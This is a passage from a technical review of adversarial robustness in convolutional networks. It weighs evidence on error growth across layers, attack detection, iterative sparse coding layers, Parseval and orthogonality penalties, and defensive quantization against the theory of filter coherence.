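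Aₖ also depends on the scale of the layers, because it compares absolute errors. Making one stage's output ten times larger and compensating in the next stage leaves the network's answers unchanged, but it multiplies one growth value by about 100 and divides the next by about 100.

Both problems affect the comparison with harmless changes less. The growth values for harmless changes contain the same size and scale factors as those for attacks, so these factors largely cancel in a test of whether an attack's growth exceeds the normal range. The finding that attacks cause abnormal growth somewhere is therefore better supported than the 70% figure or the list of positions.

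Yun and colleagues connect their measure to the Lipschitz constant. When an error grows at some stage, that stage's Lipschitz constant near the image is at least the factor by which the Euclidean distance grew. A large jump therefore proves that the stage can stretch distances strongly, but it doesn't show whether large weights, similar filters or a change in the active units caused the stretching.

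Attacks do not always push growth beyond the normal range. Every growth value stayed within its limit for about 24% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 20% of the AutoAttack images, but for fewer than 0.1% of those from projected gradient descent. These figures cover all the images the attacks produced, including any that failed to change the label.

### Detecting attacks from the shifts

A detector cannot compute the growth values directly, because it has no access to the clean image. Yun and colleagues use two substitutes. First, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of intermediate layers from those of the last hidden layer. A large reconstruction error concentrated in a few layers suggests an attack. Second, they apply slight learned transformations to the image and check whether the network's answer changes more than expected from the intermediate activations.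 They then add up how unusual the two results are to get a combined score.

For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combined score ranked an attacked image above a clean one 99.9% of the time for the fast gradient sign method and 96.0% of the time for Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Yun and colleagues then tested attacks optimised for both a wrong label and a low detection score. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the system stopped only 21% to 23% of these attacks, either by classifying the image correctly or by flagging it. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised this to 93%.

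The two goals conflicted on almost all of the 1,000 images tested, in that the change that most increased the classification error also raised the reconstruction score. But the attacker usually found a perturbation that met both goals, so an attack can produce a wrong answer without the conspicuous inconsistency between layers that is typical of standard attacks. These results don't show whether the evasive perturbations also grow more evenly, because the detector's score is only a proxy for the growth values.

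### Transformers

All the growth curves and growth values above come from convolutional networks. Yun and colleagues report that their detector also works on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, but their 12 growth measurements cover only ResNets and VGGs. They describe the concentration of growth as a hypothesis that depends on the setting and do not claim it holds for transformers trained by other methods.

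The convolutional results may not carry over to transformers. Attention layers compute weighted sums over parts of the input, using weights derived from the input itself. A perturbation can therefore change both the weights and the values they apply to, so no fixed dictionary describes the layer. Transformers also normalise the activations repeatedly, which changes the relation between absolute and relative error each time.

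### Coherence and the measured curves

None of these studies of error growth reports the mutual coherence of the filters in the same layers. They confirm that small perturbations often grow in trained networks, but they cannot show that perturbations grow faster in layers whose filters are more alike.

These measurements limit what coherence could explain. In Inception v3, attacked images, images with random noise and the two kinds of denoised image all pass through the same filters, yet their errors at the top layer differ widely. Coherence is a fixed property of the filters, so it cannot produce these differences by itself. It could only determine how much an error grows in the worst direction, or how many directions have strong growth, and the attack would then have to find one of those directions.

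A direct test would compare layers or networks that differ in coherence and record the spectral norm, the share of active units, and the absolute and relative error for each. The two VGG-16 networks of Zhang and colleagues would be a good starting point because they share an architecture and a dataset but differ several-fold in relative error. Without the other measurements, finding lower coherence in the more robust network would not show that coherence explains its smaller error, because adversarial training could also have reduced the size of the weights or changed which units respond.

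## Experiments that replace the feed-forward pass with iterative sparse coding

If interference between similar atoms makes errors grow, a coding method that removes interference should withstand attacks better than a single filtering and thresholding step. Its advantage should also be largest when the atoms are most alike. Several groups have tested this by replacing some or all of a network's feed-forward layers with iterative sparse coding.

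### One layer with a known dictionary

The synthetic test by Romano and colleagues is the cleanest of these comparisons because thresholding and basis pursuit both use the true dictionary, so any difference in accuracy must come from the coding method. Under gradient-sign attacks, basis pursuit was clearly more accurate with 150 atoms in 100 dimensions but not with 40.

With 150 atoms, thresholding cannot guarantee the label, and it can guarantee the right support only if the dictionary's coherence μ is nearly as low as possible. Each code has four non-zeros, and the smallest can be half the largest, so even without a perturbation the support condition is 4 < ½(1 + 1/(2μ)), which requires μ below about 0.071. For a dictionary of this size, μ cannot be lower than the Welch bound of 0.058.

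The guarantee for basis pursuit requires μ to be at most 1/11, or about 0.091, so it can still apply when thresholding has no guarantee. Romano and colleagues say they chose dictionaries with low coherence but don't report the values, so it is unclear whether the larger dictionary met this condition.

Both coherence and the unequal sizes of the non-zero entries affect whether thresholding finds the support here. If all four non-zeros were equal and there were no noise, thresholding could find the support whenever μ is below 1/7, or about 0.143.

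The attack also doesn't quite match the theorem, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For a given length, the most damaging small step follows the gradient, but the fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by the same amount. If the gradient's entries resemble draws from a normal distribution, a sign step raises the loss by only about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Some of the gap between the measured accuracy and the theoretical limit may therefore come from the attack.

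Romano and colleagues tested only one layer because signals that fit the multi-layer model are far harder to generate. Their test therefore provides some evidence about coherence but none about how error grows with depth.

### Trained networks with feedback loops

Romano and colleagues also compared layered thresholding with layered basis pursuit on real images. For MNIST, both networks had three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 512 filters, and one fully connected layer. The filters were 6 × 6 pixels in the first two layers and 4 × 4 in the third. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they had three layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters of 4 × 4 pixels, followed by a four-layer classifier. In the basis pursuit version, only the first three layers used feedback loops.

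Each trained network was attacked with the fast gradient sign method at increasing ε. Layered basis pursuit was consistently more robust than the feed-forward pass on all three datasets. Extra parameters can't explain the difference, because the feedback loops in layered basis pursuit add no weights.

The difference in robustness could come from the filters, however, because each network learned its own. Romano and colleagues considered giving both networks the same dictionaries but decided against it, because dictionaries trained to reconstruct images would classify poorly, and training for classification produces different dictionaries for each method. They don't report the coherence of either network's dictionaries. The more robust network may have had less coherent filters, smaller filters or a better coding method.

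The first MNIST layer is also far from meeting the theorems' conditions. It has 64 filters with 36 entries each, so by the Welch bound its coherence is at least 1/9. At that value, the basis pursuit guarantee covers at most three non-zeros per stripe, and a useful code for a handwritten digit probably needs more. The improvement on real images therefore supports iterative coding as a method but doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation of why it works.

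### Solving all the layers together

Errors accumulate in layered basis pursuit because it finishes each code before starting the next, so later layers cannot correct earlier ones.

Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2021), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, propose deep pursuit, which estimates all the codes together. It minimises

Σⱼ (½‖Γⱼ₋₁ − DⱼΓⱼ‖₂² + ξⱼ‖Γⱼ‖₁),

where Γ₀ is the input Y and all the codes are non-negative. Each middle code appears in two of the reconstruction terms. It has to reproduce the code below it, and the code above has to be able to reproduce it.

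The computation starts with an ordinary forward pass, which supplies a first guess for every code. It then makes several rounds through the network, updating each layer once per round. For a middle layer j, the update uses the gradient

Dⱼᵀ(DⱼΓⱼ − Γⱼ₋₁) + (Γⱼ − Dⱼ₊₁Γⱼ₊₁).

The first term measures how badly the code reproduces the layer below, and the second measures how far the code is from the layer above's reconstruction of it. The update moves the code against this gradient, subtracts an amount set by the penalty and replaces negative values with zero. The last layer has no layer above it, so it uses only the first term. To speed up convergence, each update starts slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of its last change. The network learns its step sizes during training.

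A small example shows which errors the feedback can correct. Let the first dictionary have two perpendicular atoms, let the second have a single atom (1, 1)/√2, and ignore the penalties. A clean signal has the first code (1, 1) and the second code √2. If a perturbation changes the input to (1.2, 0.8), layer-by-layer coding returns (1.2, 0.8) as the first code, while the joint solution returns (1.1, 0.9), which halves the error. Both methods still return √2 as the second code, because the error is perpendicular to the second layer's atom. If the perturbation instead changes the input to (1.1, 1.1), both methods overestimate the second code by 10%, because the perturbed input is itself a valid signal with a larger code.

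When the first-layer atoms are perpendicular and there are no penalties, joint coding therefore improves the middle code but leaves the deepest one unchanged. The classifier uses the deepest code, so it can benefit from joint coding only if atoms overlap or the penalties switch units off.

The joint problem can also include skip connections, which have no obvious counterpart in layered basis pursuit. Each one adds a block to the combined dictionary, and the deep frame potential measures the overlap among that dictionary's atoms.

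### Deep pursuit under attack

Cazenavette and colleagues tested deep pursuit on CIFAR-10, using small residual networks and the same networks without skip connections. A network of depth n has 6n convolutional layers and a linear classifier, according to the appendix of their 2020 preprint. They used the fast gradient sign method and computed its gradient by backpropagating through all the iterations.

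The comparison of coding methods used networks of depth 1 with six convolutional layers, all of which classified about 90% of clean images correctly. With skip connections, deep pursuit was more robust than layered basis pursuit after very few iterations. Without skip connections, it needed more iterations and was then only as robust as layered basis pursuit.

This second result is evidence against error accumulation being the main problem, at least at this depth. The versions without skip connections differ only in whether they solve the layers separately or together, so solving them together should have helped if errors had accumulated badly over six layers. The clear gain came from the skip connections, which also change how the network trains and what it can compute.

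For greater depths, Cazenavette and colleagues report results only for feed-forward networks. Residual networks became more robust as they got deeper, although the growing error bounds would suggest the opposite. Skip connections also made sufficiently deep networks more robust, but among the wider networks, those without skip connections were more robust at depths 3 and 4. Networks without skip connections became hard to train as depth increased, so poor training could explain part of their disadvantage.

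Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the reversal to how long the networks' weights kept changing during training. In the iterative networks, robustness improved mostly after the training error had levelled off. The wide residual networks reached zero training loss so quickly that their weights stopped changing before this phase. Two networks with the same layout can therefore differ in robustness.

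Cazenavette and colleagues also measured the coherence of the combined dictionary. Its deep frame potential fell as they trained deep pursuit networks with more iterations, and skip connections lowered its mutual coherence μ, although μ was a less stable measure. They conclude that both measures are good predictors of robustness. However, the number of iterations and the connections changed along with coherence, and either could have improved robustness in some other way. Separating these effects would require varying coherence while keeping the architecture and the number of iterations fixed.

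### Stability proofs and groups of atoms

Cazenavette and colleagues argue that joint coding avoids error accumulation but don't prove an error bound for it. Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022) prove one in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, and their proof also covers skip connections, feedback between layers and group sparse coding. Group sparse coding penalises the Euclidean norm of each group of coefficients, so the coefficients in a group tend to be zero or nonzero together.

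For ordinary basis pursuit with a perturbation of at most ε in any patch, their theorem requires a local sparsity of

s ≤ (c/2)(1 + 1/μ)

for some constant c between 0 and 1, and bounds the error in any entry by 2ε/((1 + μ)(1 − c)). Setting c = ⅔ gives the same sparsity condition as Romano and colleagues' theorem, with a constant of just under 6 in place of 7.5. The smallest c that the condition allows gives the bound

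2ε / (1 − (2s − 1)μ).

In this version, the bound's growth per layer depends on coherence. With four non-zeros per stripe and per patch, the bound for layered basis pursuit grows by a factor of 4 per layer at μ = 0, 6.2 at μ = 0.05 and 11 at μ = 1/11. The older bound, with its fixed constant of 7.5, grows by a factor of 15 per layer at all three values.

The bound for joint coding doesn't accumulate over layers, but its sparsity condition applies to the combined dictionary. A unit-length 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels has 144 weights, so at least one has magnitude 1/12 or more. In the combined dictionary, that weight becomes the overlap between two atoms in neighbouring layers. Each of these atoms has length √2 if there is another layer above, so the coherence is at least 1/24. With c = ⅔ and equal penalties, the theorem then allows at most eight active units among those that overlap a given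 unit, including those in the layers directly above and below. Few trained networks are likely to be that sparse.

Szeghy and colleagues tested only shallow networks. Their synthetic dictionary had 300 atoms in 100 dimensions, arranged in 75 groups of four, and each signal used eight groups. The attack took 20 gradient-sign steps. With a classification margin of 0.1, basis pursuit had low accuracy even without an attack, and that accuracy fell quickly as ε increased. Group basis pursuit classified every signal correctly at small ε but also broke down at larger values.

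The low accuracy of ordinary basis pursuit is unsurprising, because the signals have 32 non-zeros. A dictionary of 300 atoms in 100 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.08, and at 0.08 Romano and colleagues' condition allows only four non-zeros. Group basis pursuit succeeded with the same dictionary, and therefore the same coherence, but it had been given the true groups, which greatly reduces the number of possible supports. It found the exact set of active groups only about half the time, so correct labels did not depend on finding the right support.

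On MNIST, Szeghy and colleagues used one fully connected layer with 256 atoms in 32 groups of eight. The best method under direct attack passed only the norm of each group's coefficients to the classifier. Ordinary and group basis pursuit were less accurate, and neither was more accurate than the other at every ε. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.14, about 0.5% of the typical norm of the standardised images.

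Szeghy and colleagues also tested three feed-forward networks. One of them, a transformer, was the most accurate method on MNIST at the largest ε, but this is not a fair comparison with the pursuit methods because the attack on the feed-forward networks used perturbations computed for group basis pursuit. The researchers call MNIST and their attack too simple compared with real-world conditions.

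### Attacks through the iterations

An attacker who knows the weights of an iterative layer can backpropagate through all its steps, though this takes more memory and time. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) calls this an unrolled attack. It also tests its iterative defence against attacks that use an approximate gradient, which takes less computation, and against attacks computed only on the undefended system.

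Even with the full gradient, a one-step attack may be too weak, so evaluators now look for signs that an attack has failed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, checks that accuracy falls as the number of attack steps or ε increases, and that attacks using the gradient do more damage than those that only query the output. Romano et al. and Cazenavette et al. used only one-step attacks, so their results don't show whether accuracy would fall with more steps.

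Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*. They replaced convolutional layers in a ResNet with iterative sparse coding layers and kept the atoms at unit length. Iterative coding by itself gave almost no protection against projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, where the network's accuracy was 0.11%. Its accuracy was 29.95% for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5.

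Dai and colleagues then raised the penalty λ at test time without retraining, and accuracy rose to 35.18% and 62.80%. A larger penalty allows a larger mismatch between the input and its reconstruction, which is consistent with the basis pursuit theorem, where the penalty has to grow with the perturbation. But Dai and colleagues had computed the perturbations for the network with its original penalty of 0.1, so the gain shows that these attacks transfer poorly to a network with a different penalty. An attacker who knew the new penalty could compute the gradient for that network and might remove much of the gain.

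*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts sparse autoencoders, which re-encode a layer's activations using a few active features, into language models. Attacks computed on the original model succeeded less often when the codes were sparser, and inserting the autoencoder in early-to-middle layers helped most. These attacks were also transferred rather than computed on the modified model, and sparse autoencoders normally compute their codes in one pass, so the result is only weak evidence of how iterative coding would perform under direct attack.

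### Why an accurate solver can still be attacked

Solving the sparse coding problem exactly does not make a layer immune to adversarial perturbations. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) attacked standard, untrained iterative solvers and found them vulnerable too. The perturbation changes the objective, so the solver correctly finds the minimum of a different problem.

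Coherence affects how far a perturbation can move the solution. In ordinary least squares, the worst perturbation of length ε moves the solution by ε divided by the smallest singular value of the dictionary. For two unit-length atoms with inner product μ, this shift is ε/√(1 − μ), which is about 1.4ε when the atoms are 60 degrees apart and 8ε at 10 degrees.

Sofer and colleagues also bound the sensitivity of a solver that stops after T iterations. With the usual step size and a dictionary that has more atoms than dimensions, the bound is T/σ, where σ is the dictionary's spectral norm. The bound increases with every iteration, but Cazenavette and colleagues' networks became more robust with more iterations. The bound is probably loose, because it adds up the largest possible effect of each iteration as if they all changed the code in the same direction.

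In their experiments, a solver with learned weights was more sensitive than the standard solver with fixed weights. Adversarial training reduced this sensitivity but slightly lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The networks of Romano and colleagues and of Cazenavette and colleagues also use learned dictionaries and run a fixed number of iterations, so they may be less stable than the solver they are based on.

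### Recent tests with random noise

The newest sparse coding networks show clear gains against random noise. In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each layer of a ResNet-18 learns its own penalty and runs two iterations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise levels. The last column is for networks that also adapted their penalties using 100 unlabelled noisy images.

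| Network | No adaptation | Adapted penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 44.43% | – |
| Sparse coding in the first layer | 51.62% | 66.79% |
| Sparse coding in all convolutional layers | 53.98% | 68.34% |

Most of the gain in the middle column comes from replacing the first layer. Replacing all the other layers as well adds only 2.4 points and cuts training speed from 1,324 to 463 images per second. If iterative coding helped mainly by stopping errors from growing with depth, replacing the later layers should have added more.

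The penalties may account for little of the gain from adaptation. Updating only the normalisation statistics of Dai and colleagues' network raised its accuracy from 50.58% to 64.91%, and adapting its penalty gave 65.26%. Qin and colleagues say their adaptation can also update these statistics.

The learned penalties were generally larger in later layers, as the theorem for layered basis pursuit would require. But the networks learned them from clean images, so there was no perturbation to suppress. Qin and colleagues instead suggest that later layers can discard more information because they are closer to the final answer. The size of a penalty also depends on the scale of a layer's activations, so larger values don't necessarily mean that a layer removes a larger share of its input.

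## Experiments that train filters towards orthogonality

Other experiments keep the ordinary forward pass instead of using iterative coding, and change the filters, usually with a training penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular. Romano and colleagues cite one such method, Parseval networks, as practical support for their theory, but its designers wanted nearly perpendicular filters for a different reason, which doesn't involve sparse codes or coherence.

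### Products of Lipschitz constants

If one layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. For K layers f₁ to f_K,

Lip(f_K ∘ ⋯ ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(f₁) × ⋯ × Lip(f_K),

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm. The bound for a plain ReLU network is therefore the product of its layers' spectral norms, which grows exponentially with depth if the norms are typically above 1. This is a rival explanation of error amplification. It depends on the largest singular value of each layer, which large weights can raise even if all the filters are perpendicular.

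In one of the first papers on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues used the product of the layers' spectral norms to bound how much image classifiers can amplify a perturbation, and found the bounds very large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to that paper and warns that the product is usually far too pessimistic for an ordinary network. Suppose one layer scales two perpendicular directions by 8 and 0.5, and the next scales the same directions by 0.5 and 8. The product of the spectral norms is 64, but the two layers together multiply every perturbation by 4.

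A known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate from a single forward pass. If L is the constant of the function that computes the class scores, and ρ is the gap between the two highest scores, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

ρ / (√2 L)

can change the label. The √2 is there because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. With ρ = 2, the certified radius is 1.41 for L = 1 but only 0.0014 for L = 1,000. A network can therefore become more robust in two ways, by amplifying less or by separating the classes more widely.

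### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, set out to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1. They write each layer's filters as the rows of a matrix W and add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖².

In practice, they take one small step on this penalty after each ordinary training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²) without changing the singular directions, so values above 1 shrink and values between 0 and 1 grow. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 falls by only 0.0018 per step, but these changes add up over tens of thousands of training steps. In a fully connected network trained this way, the singular values clustered tightly around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread.

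Convolutional layers need a further correction because overlapping filter positions use each input value several times. For one-dimensional filters of width 3, this can multiply the Euclidean norm by √3, so Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by √3.

Skip connections also need a constraint. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so its Lipschitz constant can be 2 even if those layers have a constant of 1. Over the 12 blocks of the Wide ResNet in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bound could reach 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which brings the bound for each block back to 1.

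The table gives accuracy under fast gradient sign method attacks, without adversarial training. The perturbation's relative Euclidean norm is about 0.3% at 50 decibels, 0.6% at 45, 1% at 40 and 2.2% at 33.

| Dataset and network | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonality only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 88.56% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
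| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonality only | 81.07% | 70.33% | 63.78% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |

At 40 decibels on CIFAR-100, the orthogonality step adds 5.4 points of accuracy, and averaging in the skip connections adds another 5.4. At 33 decibels, the networks with orthogonality alone are less accurate than the ordinary ones on both datasets. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from the averaging, which has nothing to do with how similar the filters are. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the orthogonality step improves accuracy by less than 1.3 points at every noise level, with or without the averaging.

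Adversarial training helped far more than Parseval training against the larger perturbations. At 33 decibels on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ordinary network scored 84.87%, compared with 69.10% for the Parseval network. At 50 decibels the Parseval network scored higher, 93.03% against 91.17%. Combining the two methods did not reliably help. On CIFAR-100 at 33 decibels, the combination scored 39.56%, below either method alone.

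The two methods also seem to work differently. Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions capture 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. In the third hidden layer of their fully connected CIFAR-10 network, which has 2,048 units, Parseval training used 82% of the available dimensions and adversarial training used 0.4%, or about eight. The units in the adversarially trained layer must have responded to real images in ways very similar to one another. Yet the two methods made this type of network about equally robust.

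All these attacks took a single gradient step, so the results show that the method helps against a weak attack, but not how much error a stronger one could cause.

### Tight frames with identical atoms

Romano and colleagues describe their work as a theoretical explanation for the success of Parseval networks. They note that the penalty encourages a low *average* coherence, but their error bounds depend on mutual coherence, which is a maximum.

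The two can be completely different. Take the dictionary

D = [I, I]/√2,

which contains every coordinate direction twice. Since DDᵀ = (I + I)/2 = I, it is a tight frame with a spectral norm of 1. All its non-zero singular values are 1, so the Parseval step leaves it unchanged. But its atoms come in identical pairs, so after scaling them to unit length, μ = 1. The sparse coding theorems guarantee nothing for this dictionary, although filtering with it preserves the length of every signal and every perturbation:

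‖Dᵀx‖² = xᵀDDᵀx = ‖x‖².

Average coherence doesn't reveal the problem. This dictionary has 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. When the atoms are scaled to unit length, the root-mean-square inner product between different atoms is 0.071, the lowest possible value for 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, because nearly all the pairs are perpendicular. Random unit vectors have a higher average, about 0.1, even though their largest overlap is typically only about 0.4.

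The same trick works on a whole trained network. We can replace each hidden unit with two copies, dividing the weights and bias of each copy by √2 and the next layer's weights on both copies by √2 as well. Together the copies have the same effect as the original unit, so the network's outputs, its adversarial perturbations and the Euclidean error at every layer stay the same, but every hidden layer now has a coherence of 1. High mutual coherence therefore cannot by itself make a network amplify errors.

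Low coherence doesn't guarantee a small spectral norm either. For 150 unit-length atoms in 100 dimensions, the squared singular values add up to 150. At most 100 of them are non-zero, so the largest squared value is at least 1.5. The spectral norm is therefore at least √1.5, or about 1.22, however well spread the atoms are. Scaling up the filters raises the norm further without changing the coherence μ.

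### The link that does hold

For m atoms of unit length, coherence does limit the spectral norm. The earlier argument for fixed supports gave a squared singular value of at most 1 + (s − 1)μ, because each active atom overlaps at most s − 1 others. If all m atoms can be active, each overlaps at most m − 1 others, so the squared spectral norm is at most 1 + (m − 1)μ. It is also at least 1 + μ, as one can check by giving equal weight to the two closest atoms and none to the others, with a minus sign on one of them if their inner product is negative. Together,

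1 + μ ≤ ‖D‖² ≤ 1 + (m − 1)μ.

Dictionaries with the same coherence μ can have very different norms when they contain many atoms. For example, take two dictionaries of 100 atoms in 100 dimensions, both with μ = 0.1. In the first, every pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.1, so the squared norm is 10.9 and the norm is 3.3. In the second, the atoms form 50 pairs, with an inner product of 0.1 within each pair and zero between pairs, so the norm is 1.05. Over five such layers, the product of the norms is about 392 for the first dictionary and 1.27 for the second.

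When there are no more atoms than dimensions, a dictionary of unit-length atoms has a spectral norm of 1 exactly when μ = 0. Most layers of the Wide ResNet in the Parseval experiments have no more filters than weights per filter. For example, a 3 × 3 layer with 160 input channels and 160 filters has 1,440 weights per filter, so all its filters can be perpendicular at any one position. In these layers, the penalty makes the filters less alike and limits their spectral norm at the same time, so we cannot tell from the results which change helped.

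A Parseval layer can be safe by the Lipschitz argument and still fail the sparse coding conditions badly, because those conditions also compare shifted copies of a filter. The filter (1, 1, 1)/√3 from the earlier example satisfies the Parseval penalty exactly. Dividing its output by √3 gives a moving average of three values, which never increases the Euclidean norm of a perturbation. But the convolutional dictionary made of the filter's shifted copies has a coherence of ⅔.

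### Defensive quantization

Lin and colleagues use the Parseval penalty to counter the loss of robustness that rounding causes. Rounding removes small errors in the activations but enlarges bigger ones, so it should improve robustness if earlier layers keep the errors small. Their method, defensive quantization, adds (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² for every layer to the training loss and uses the Parseval averaging in skip connections.

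They tested it with the same CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet and gradient-sign attack (ε = 8) as in their rounding experiments. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images, with activations at full precision or rounded to 1 to 5 bits.

| Penalty weight β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
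| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

With the strongest penalty in the table, every rounded network was slightly more accurate than the full-precision one, whereas without a penalty rounding lowered accuracy. The penalty raised accuracy by about 10 points at full precision and 42 points at 1 or 2 bits, so most of its effect at low precision came from preventing the loss caused by rounding.

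Clean accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9% at full precision and from 42.0% to 95.8% at 1 bit. In a separate test with 4-bit activations, accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and declined slowly at higher values. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty becoming too strong for the network to train well.

These gains nearly vanish under a stronger attack. Lin and colleagues also tested the networks against ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8. The ordinary full-precision network had 1% accuracy, and a 1-bit network with β = 0.002 had 4%. At ε = 16, both had 0%. The penalty helped more when combined with adversarial training. For networks trained on attacks that take a random step and then a gradient-sign step, the penalty raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 43% to 50% at ε = 8 and from 11% to 22% at ε = 16.

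Lin and colleagues also attacked the networks with perturbations computed on a separate VGG-16, to check that the defence did not merely make gradients less useful to the attacker. They report consistent improvements, but their CIFAR-10 results without adversarial training are mixed. Under transferred projected gradient descent attacks at ε = 8, the defended network had 50% accuracy, compared with 64% for the ordinary network.

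The method doesn't strictly enforce a Lipschitz constant of 1. Lin and colleagues don't mention dividing the outputs of convolutional layers to correct for overlapping positions, without which a 3 × 3 layer that satisfies the penalty can still stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to 3. Each layer also includes batch normalisation, which rescales every channel and can undo a limit on the weights. Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it can move arbitrarily close activations a full step apart.

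The results support the claim that keeping activation errors small protects a rounded network. They are weaker evidence about coherence, because the penalty changes the filters' lengths as well as their angles, and the defended networks differ in their skip connections.

### Penalising mutual coherence itself

Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, come closest to training for low mutual coherence. They write the filters as the columns of W and penalise the largest absolute entry of WᵀW − I. If the filters have unit length, this entry equals the mutual coherence μ. Otherwise, the diagonal also contributes, so the penalty pushes the filters' lengths towards 1.

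They compare it with three alternatives. Soft orthogonality is the Parseval penalty, the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Double soft orthogonality adds the same sum for WWᵀ − I. The third, which they call SRIP, penalises the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, which pushes all the singular values of W towards 1. The table gives error rates on clean images, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second.

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | ResNeXt 29-8-64 |
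|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.04% / 25.42% | 4.16% / 20.50% | 3.70% / 18.53% |
| Soft orthogonality | 6.78% / 25.01% | 3.76% / 18.56% | 3.58% / 17.59% |
| Double soft orthogonality | 7.04% / 25.83% | 3.86% / 18.21% | 3.85% / 19.78% |
| Mutual coherence | 6.97% / 25.43% | 3.68% / 18.90% | 3.65% / 17.62% |
| SRIP | 6.55% / 25.14% | 3.60% / 18.19% | 3.48% / 16.99% |

The coherence penalty usually lowered the error, but SRIP gave a lower error in all six comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the coherence penalty does worse because filter lengths sometimes drift far from 1 during training, and because a maximum is harder to optimise than a smooth sum.

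However, the gaps between penalties are hard to interpret. Expanding the squares shows that ‖WᵀW − I‖² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖² differ only by a constant, so double soft orthogonality is soft orthogonality at twice the strength. The ResNeXt's error on CIFAR-100 was 17.59% with one and 19.78% with the other. This difference can come only from the penalty's strength or from chance, and it is five times as large as any gap in the table between the coherence penalty and soft orthogonality.

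SRIP also does little to reduce coherence in a layer with more filters than inputs. The filters are then linearly dependent, so the spectral norm of WᵀW − I is at least 1. If computed exactly, the penalty stays at 1 until the spectral norm of W exceeds √2. In such layers it therefore limits amplification but does not separate similar filters.

Bansal and colleagues show that a coherence penalty is practical and can improve clean accuracy, but they did not test Romano and colleagues' prediction about robustness to adversarial perturbations. They also don't report the coherence of the trained filters. Training lasted 200 or 300 epochs, depending on the network, but they reduced the penalties in stages and switched them off after 120 epochs because orthogonality helped early in training and could slightly hurt at the end. The final filters may therefore have been more alike than the penalty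 alone would suggest.

### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

More recent work builds orthogonality into the layer instead of encouraging it with a penalty. One method starts from a matrix A for which Aᵀ = −A and computes the weights as

(I − A)⁻¹(I + A),

which is always an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, with a and −a as the only non-zero entries of A, the result is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). Training can change a freely, and the layer never stops being a rotation.

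A square orthogonal matrix has perpendicular unit-length rows and columns, so its coherence is 0 and all its singular values are 1. It preserves the lengths of both the clean signal and the perturbation, so neither the absolute nor the relative error grows in the linear step. A spectral norm of 1 alone would not prevent the relative error from growing, because a layer could preserve the perturbation's length and shrink the signal.

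Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, say that orthogonal weights make the product bound tight but have required a lot of computation, and that most certified networks had at most 32 million parameters. Their method multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a power series approximate them well. Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

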